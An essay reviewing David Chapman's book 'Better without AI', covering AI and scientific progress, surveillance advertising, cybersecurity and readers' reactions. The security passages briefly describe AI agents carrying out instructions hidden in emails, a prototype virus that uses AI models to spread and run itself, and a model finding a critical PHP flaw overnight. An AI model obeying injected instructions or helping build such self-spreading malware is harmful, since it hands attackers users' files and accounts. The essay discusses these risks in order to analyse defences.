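Many people would accept some risk from AI in return for faster cures. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) presents the strongest form of this hope, that AI able to do research might drive a century of technological progress in a few years. Chapman devotes the fourth chapter of his book to answering the hope for faster progress. According to Arnold's notes, he thinks AI may be unnecessary for rapid progress, or even irrelevant to it, and complains that there are no good explanations of how AI would bring it about.

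Forecasts of an AI-driven boom assume that a shortage of intelligence limits science, and Chapman thinks they rely on a crude picture of how scientists work. He suggests studying what the best scientists do differently. He also argues that progress requires experiments, and that proposals to speed up science by having AI automate them appear mistaken, since even a more intelligent biologist has to wait for cells to grow.

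Chapman concedes that narrow AI, meaning systems specialised for particular technical tasks, is probably feasible, useful and safe, and he wants people to build it. *Keep The Future Human* makes nearly the same case, arguing that physics already has physicists, so we should give them powerful tools. But many of the best scientific tools, including AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are neural networks. Chapman can recommend them without contradicting *Gradient Dissent* only if somebody checks their output, as biologists do when they compare a predicted shape with a measured one.

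### What happened in mathematics

Chapman's forecast failed for mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Futurism reported that more than 150 experts then signed the Leiden Declaration, warning governments not to "believe the hype". In November AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. djbinder's LessWrong post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026) found that in six months mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the 100 open problems that papers mention most often, more than from 1992 to 2025.

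djbinder found no support for the idea that AI is merely good at searching for counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results from the past decade.

Mathematics suits AI unusually well. It needs no laboratory, and other people can check a proof even if its source is unreliable, so a system can fail many times and still be useful. Grace had made an exception for mathematics and other fields where results depend on a few very capable people. Chapman made no such exception, so these facts about mathematics don't save his claim.

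The results also weaken his hope of getting the benefits from narrow AI alone. GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved another of Erdős's problems, is a general-purpose model. Companies can use such models for persuasion or hacking as well as for number theory.

### Solving problems and understanding them

In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but objected that AI companies use famous problems as a benchmark when solving them is only a proxy for understanding, which is what mathematicians want. A famous problem is valuable largely because people invent new ideas while trying to solve it. If a machine's proof teaches nobody anything, the benchmark score rises but mathematics gains much less than the score suggests.

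That is the same fault as the texture classifier's, but in a whole discipline instead of a network. It also fits Chapman's repeated complaint that AI researchers pursue impressive results instead of understanding. Krenn and Champion (2026) likewise call understanding one of the main aims of science and want researchers to study how autonomous science would affect it.

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis says mathematicians were partly to blame for the confusion. They rewarded whoever proved a theorem first, although everyone knew that much of the hard work lay in making sense of existing results.

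The distinction doesn't save Chapman's forecast, because a correct proof settles a question and people can study it afterwards. Jared Lichtman, who had spent four years on a related conjecture, judged GPT-5.4 Pro's proof worthy of "The Book", the imaginary volume in which Erdős said God keeps the most beautiful proofs. So at least some of what AI produces helps people understand. Nobody can yet say how much, because AI has been producing such results for less time than mathematicians take to absorb a new idea.

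### Medicine, laboratories and institutions

Chapman's doubts have yet to be tested on material progress. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine gave the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that the company found with generative AI. Phase 3 is the last large test before approval. Insilico says it took about eighteen months to get from a biological target to a candidate molecule. Human trials began around the start of 2022, and the lead investigator expects approval in three to four years if all goes well.

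These dates mostly support Chapman's argument. Even if AI had found the molecule overnight, patients would still have had to wait for most of a decade. But AI could also help by choosing better candidates. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, so a company that halved its failure rate would produce several times as many drugs without speeding up any trials. One drug in Phase 3 is not enough to show whether AI is choosing better candidates.

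Automation has gone further than Chapman expected. AI systems now run laboratory experiments with little human help, according to Foresight Institute's *What happens when you let an AI run a science lab*, and the early results include personalised cancer vaccines. This addresses his complaint that nobody could explain how AI would help with experiments. Some experiments will still be slow, because a robot that can run a thousand dishes at once cannot shorten a five-year survival study.

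Chapman would rather reform the institutions. Fluidity's *Scientific Progress Without AI* (2024) summarises his advice, which is to stop obstructing scientists, teach ordinary ones what exceptional ones do, and encourage "scenius", the communal genius of a small group whose members push each other to do better work. He refers readers to the economist Matt Clancy's review of the evidence that progress has slowed.

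Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) agree with Chapman on this. *Could AI slow science?* describes a "production-progress paradox", in which the number of papers and researchers has grown enormously but breakthroughs have not kept pace. AI could make this worse if universities keep rewarding quantity, because it makes papers easier to write without giving scientists more time to read them.

Some early evidence supports this. Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026) reports on applications to two American funding agencies. At the National Institutes of Health, proposals with stronger signs of AI use were more likely to be funded, and the funded projects led to more papers, but not to more highly cited ones. At the National Science Foundation, AI use made no significant difference to funding or to the number of papers. The study looked at AI help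 with writing proposals, so it is weak evidence about AI that does the science itself.

Patient funding seems to have had the opposite effect. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Pierre Azoulay and colleagues compared biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which gives long grants and tolerates early failure, with similarly accomplished biologists on ordinary government grants. The Hughes group produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate. But the institute had picked people it thought exceptional, and the study could only partly correct for that. The comparison also doesn't explain how to create a scenius on purpose. Chapman's alternative needs that explanation, since he rejects forecasts of AI-driven progress for lacking one.

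## What does the book ask people to do, and how did readers respond?

In the blurb, Chapman describes *Better without AI* as a call to action that anyone can join. Its third chapter recommends seven actions. According to Fluidity's *Practical Actions You Can Take Against AI Risks, and, End Digital Surveillance* (2023), he addresses them to the general public, computer professionals, AI ethics and safety organisations, funders and governments.

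| Action | Who would act | What it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| End digital surveillance | Internet users, programmers, legislators | Companies building the databases of personal information that harmful AI relies on |
| Develop and mandate intrinsic cybersecurity | Engineers, governments | Criminals, states or AI systems gaining power by breaking into computers |
| Mistrust machine learning | Users, regulators, engineers | People depending on neural networks for work they do unreliably |
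| Fight DOOM AI with SCIENCE! and ENGINEERING!! | Researchers, funders | Companies releasing systems that nobody understands |
| Spurn artificial ideology | Anyone who uses social media | People passing on the beliefs that recommender systems spread |
| Recognize that AI is probably net harmful | Everyone | People putting off a shutdown in the hope of making AI safe |
| Create a negative public image for AI | The public | Companies paying for AI research to improve their reputations |

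The third and fourth actions are only as convincing as the view of neural networks Chapman bases them on. Spurning artificial ideology is harder to put into practice. In summarizing the chapter, Arnold tells readers "You can resist", but people usually mistake an ideology they have absorbed for their own opinion. When researchers reordered people's feeds on X, about three-quarters of the participants noticed no effect. And one person who stops sharing furious posts barely changes what a recommender system learns, because it also learns from millions of others.

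A reviewer on LessWrong liked that Chapman borrows from consumer protection. The reviewer reads him as wanting stricter rules on data collection, and wanting people to treat AI-generated content as a hazard that deserves legal and social penalties, much like a carcinogen in a product. Consumer campaigners have won many such fights, and people with no talent for alignment theory can join in. A Los Angeles jury has since treated social media similarly, ruling that Meta and YouTube had intentionally built addictive platforms that harmed a girl who had used them since childhood, according to *Why recommender systems need diversity*.

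### Would ending surveillance starve recommender systems?

When someone opens a web page, code on the page can report the visit to advertising companies, along with details that identify the device. The companies match this with visits to other sites, and data brokers add information from phone apps, such as where the person goes. Chapman considers the resulting databases a main resource for harmful AI. He thinks eliminating them would reduce several major risks, and that both technical and political ways of doing so are feasible.

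The notes to the chapter link to a lawsuit in which the US Federal Trade Commission accused a data broker, Kochava, of selling data that tracked people at reproductive health clinics and places of worship. They also link to guides for people who want to protect themselves. The easiest step is to install a blocker, which stops a browser from loading ads and much of the tracking code. Fluidity points out that even the FBI recommends one as protection against criminals.

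Blocking trackers does little to deprive a recommender system of data, though. Someone who blocks every tracker still shows YouTube which videos they watch there, and its recommender system relies most on those records. Ending tracking across sites would therefore hurt data brokers and advertisers much more than Mooglebook's feeds. To affect the feeds, a law would have to limit what a company can do with records of its own users' behaviour.

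The EU has partly done this. Its Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not depend on profiling the user. It also bans them from using sensitive personal data, such as religion or health, to target ads, a ban that the campaign group People vs Big Tech counts among its victories. But users have to switch to the unprofiled feed themselves, and companies can still target ads with less sensitive data.

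Legislators could instead target the income from surveillance advertising. The ACLU of Massachusetts' *The big lie behind Big Tech's anti-privacy campaign* puts the largest companies' combined income from it at half a trillion dollars a year. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, wants governments to ban such advertising outright. EFF argues that advertisers would then have to go back to the methods they had used for centuries.

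One drawback of a ban is that targeted advertising pays for services that most people get free. Ng (2025), in *Algorithmic Advertising as a Wicked Problem*, adds that it matches people with products they want, and that its harms and benefits fall unequally on different groups. A more serious difficulty for Chapman is that a social media company that could not target advertisements would still earn more when people stayed longer, so its engineers would still train the feed to keep them there. Television channels sold their viewers' attention for decades without knowing who was watching.

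American law is much further from what Chapman wants. Members of Congress proposed a Banning Surveillance Advertising Act in 2022, but Congress never passed it. *Surveillance Advertising*, from the trade publication AdExchanger, criticised the bill for forbidding some advertisements merely because they used personal information. Stucke (2025) examined twenty state privacy laws and found that they fall short and may entrench the few companies that hold the most data. He argues that more competition can make matters worse when the market rewards companies for surveillance and manipulation. Chapman treats the companies as one Mooglebook for a similar reason.

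States are still trying to regulate online platforms. In April 2026 a Vermont House committee was considering a Data Privacy and Online Surveillance Act, which Garcia and White (2026) supported in *Check My Ads Institute Written Testimony in support of S.71*. In December 2025 MediaPost reported that New York had passed a law requiring warnings on platforms with features such as automatically playing videos. The same month a federal judge blocked an Arkansas social media law because it likely violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. American legislators may find it easier to regulate data than what a feed shows.

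Chatbots complicate the plan further. Amnesty International's *Enormous data pipelines powering major generative AI systems* (2026) describes how companies build them from billions of public posts and images, which a ban on tracking would leave online. A chatbot also needs very little personal data to be persuasive, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring arguments to individuals had comparatively little effect. But OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, according to MediaPost. People tell chatbots things they would never post in public, and a company that sells advertising beside those conversations has a motive to prolong and learn from them.

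Ending surveillance would still be worthwhile because, as Chapman says in his first chapter, a record of who visits which clinic or mosque gives power to whoever holds it. A persecuting government could use that record even without a recommender system.

### Making computers harder to break into

The second action has held up better. Chapman (2023) blames insecure software on weak incentives, and these are easy to see. A company that releases a program early gets the sales, while its customers bear most of the harm if someone breaks in. He therefore wants governments to mandate security as well as engineers to develop it.

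Intrinsic security means designing a system so that certain attacks cannot work, instead of repairing each flaw after it turns up. For example, many serious flaws occur when a program writes data past the end of the memory set aside for it, which can let an attacker replace the program's instructions. Programmers using the language C have to remember to prevent this every time, but the language Rust prevents nearly all such errors automatically.

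The EU passed something like Chapman's mandate in 2024. Its Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of most products that contain software to design them securely and supply updates. The main requirements are due to apply from December 2027.

AI made the matter urgent before then. *AI Security Policy* (ekr, 2026) calls AI models a powerful dual-use security tool, one that helps both attackers and defenders. A case from October 2026 shows how little skill it now takes to find a serious flaw. Researchers had found a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. A second team, which knew only that something was wrong, found the same flaw in one night by telling a leading model little more than to look for bad vulnerabilities in PHP. According to Amazon, attackers were exploiting the flaw four days before the maintainers published a fix.

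In the long run this could favour defenders, because they can search their own code before releasing it, and a flaw they remove is gone for everyone. In the meantime they have to repair decades of old software in a hurry. If that software had been intrinsically secure, they would have much less to repair.

In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a worse possibility. Researchers in Canada and Britain built a prototype virus that uses AI models to break into computers, then runs the models on those computers to find ways to infect more. Nobody has to keep paying for it or directing it. Because such a virus gets its computing power from the computers it infects, better security would reduce that power as well as limit the damage.

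However, companies are also adding a kind of insecurity that better programming languages can't remove. Krebs on Security (2026) discusses OpenClaw, an AI agent that people install on their own computers and give access to their files and online accounts. Such agents can treat data as code. An ordinary mail program displays an email, but an agent may carry out instructions hidden in it. According to ekr, nobody knows how to eliminate this risk entirely. Engineers can limit what an agent can access, but tight restrictions make it less useful, and many users will choose convenience.

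So intrinsic cybersecurity also requires people to mistrust machine learning. OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, shows the need for both. Willison (2026) compiled a timeline of the attack from OpenAI's presentation at a security conference.

### Giving AI a bad name

Chapman wants people to shut down existing AI systems rather than settle for making them safer. In Chartable's summary of the sixth action, he says "we should shut them down, not pussyfoot around". Readers on LessWrong doubted that anyone could do this. One thought that only a huge disaster short of extinction would create enough support for a worldwide ban on powerful AI. Another pointed out that each company or country has a reason to race ahead whatever the others do. A third suggested treaties like those on nuclear weapons, but worried that someone would invent a technology the treaties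 did not cover.

Chapman's seventh action avoids this problem by targeting the funding. He thinks most money for AI research comes from the advertising industry, which may mainly want a good corporate image to offset the obvious harm it does. If so, bad publicity would remove its reason to pay. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) had already compared technology companies' funding of academic research with the tobacco industry's. Few people today would trust a public health conference funded by cigarette companies.

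The argument was reasonable when research laboratories earned little and brought their owners prestige. By 2026, investors were funding research because they expected a profit. Companies were selling AI to businesses and the public on an enormous scale, and they could put up with a bad reputation as long as customers kept buying.

People keep adopting AI even though many are worried about it. In 2025 the Pew Research Center found that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. But 34% had used ChatGPT, about twice the share in 2023. In a comment that Willison (2025) published that September, the writer accepted nearly every common criticism of AI, but observed that competing to express them most scathingly had "done zero to slow down adoption". AI apps were at the top of virtually every app store because individuals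 chose to download them.

Tobacco is a more encouraging precedent than it first appears, because bad publicity reduced smoking mostly by making laws possible. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965 and about 12% in 2022, after decades of taxes, advertising restrictions and bans on smoking indoors. Bad publicity may lead to laws on AI too. *AI Is Losing The PR Battle And The Consequences Could Be Huge* describes distrust of AI companies on both the left and the right, and predicts that politicians will make use of it. But smokers have a reason to stop because they mainly damage their own health. Chatbot users have less reason, because they get the benefit themselves while harms such as a weaker court system or a more hostile public affect everyone a little.

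The campaign could also backfire. In chavenet's MetaFilter thread, a commenter warned of "criti-hype", criticism that makes AI sound so powerful that people give its developers more money. Company heads also talk up AI's dangers. Fast Company Middle East contrasts them with Steve Jobs, who didn't dwell on how the iPhone might undermine democracy when he launched it. The media-analysis firm CARMA named Anthropic, which has long talked about the dangers of AI, the year's standout performer for reputation after the company clashed publicly with the US government. A book that warns of apocalypse could also help AI companies in this way. Chapman's complaint that neural networks are expensive and unreliable would probably do more damage to AI's image, since no company wants to advertise that.

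### A small readership

Few people seem to have read the book, and most of the published reactions are comments by ordinary readers. The best-known person to recommend Chapman is Bruce Schneier, a security expert, who wrote "David Chapman is good on scary AI" in brackets near the end of *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (1 June 2023). Schneier was explaining why he had signed the statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He did not expect extinction, but he thought AI was a risk to take seriously without panicking, and he agreed with critics who wanted more attention to urgent harms.

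Schneier's one-line comment refers to a topic rather than the whole book, but he has relevant expertise and had reached a similar position on his own. In 2018, he wrote that he saw fear of AI more as a mirror of our own society than as a sign of the future, and that most of the security risks were already present in simpler technologies.

The LessWrong discussion had thirteen comments, several of them long and favourable. One reader called the book a surprisingly comprehensive synthesis of ideas from that community and Chapman's earlier work. They were not fully convinced that Mooglebook would cause a catastrophe, but now took the possibility much more seriously. This is useful evidence that the argument can persuade people who already know the literature, though the site attracts people who worry about AI.

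Commenters on MetaFilter were less friendly. A January 2025 thread there had 21 comments, many about other things, including a short story about automation. One commenter found the book refreshing and measured. Another, Anonymous Function, accepted that AI is doing harm but called the book "a very strange read" and a popular-science polemic, and complained that Chapman counts recommender systems, web advertising, corporate behaviour and various social ills as AI.

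Recommender systems do use machine learning, so Chapman can fairly call them AI. The rest of the complaint has some merit, because if the trouble comes from selling attention, a company could cause much of it with simple software, and shutting down AI would leave the cause in place. Another commenter, Molesome, asked whether the root evil was therefore capitalism. The complaint doesn't undermine Chapman's first two proposed actions, because laws on surveillance and security would work whatever people called the software.

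Ten people had rated Chapman's book on Goodreads, with an average of four stars out of five, and three had written reviews. One said it had changed their thinking about the threat of AI more than any other book in twenty years. Brigitte Gemme said it helped her think more clearly about AI, but she found Chapman "a bit pompous" and thought a long article would have made the point more sharply. She also doubted that a movement would arise to carry out his programme. Timon Ruban agreed that new pools of power were the real danger, but less than four months after the paperback came out, he thought many of the claims already seemed out of date.

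Ruban's complaint applies mainly to Chapman's claims about what language models can do. Chapman's advice on surveillance and security depends much less on how good those models are. He calls AI "harmful and risky" on the front page of *Meaningness* and recommends *Better without AI* to anyone who wants to know how to stop it.
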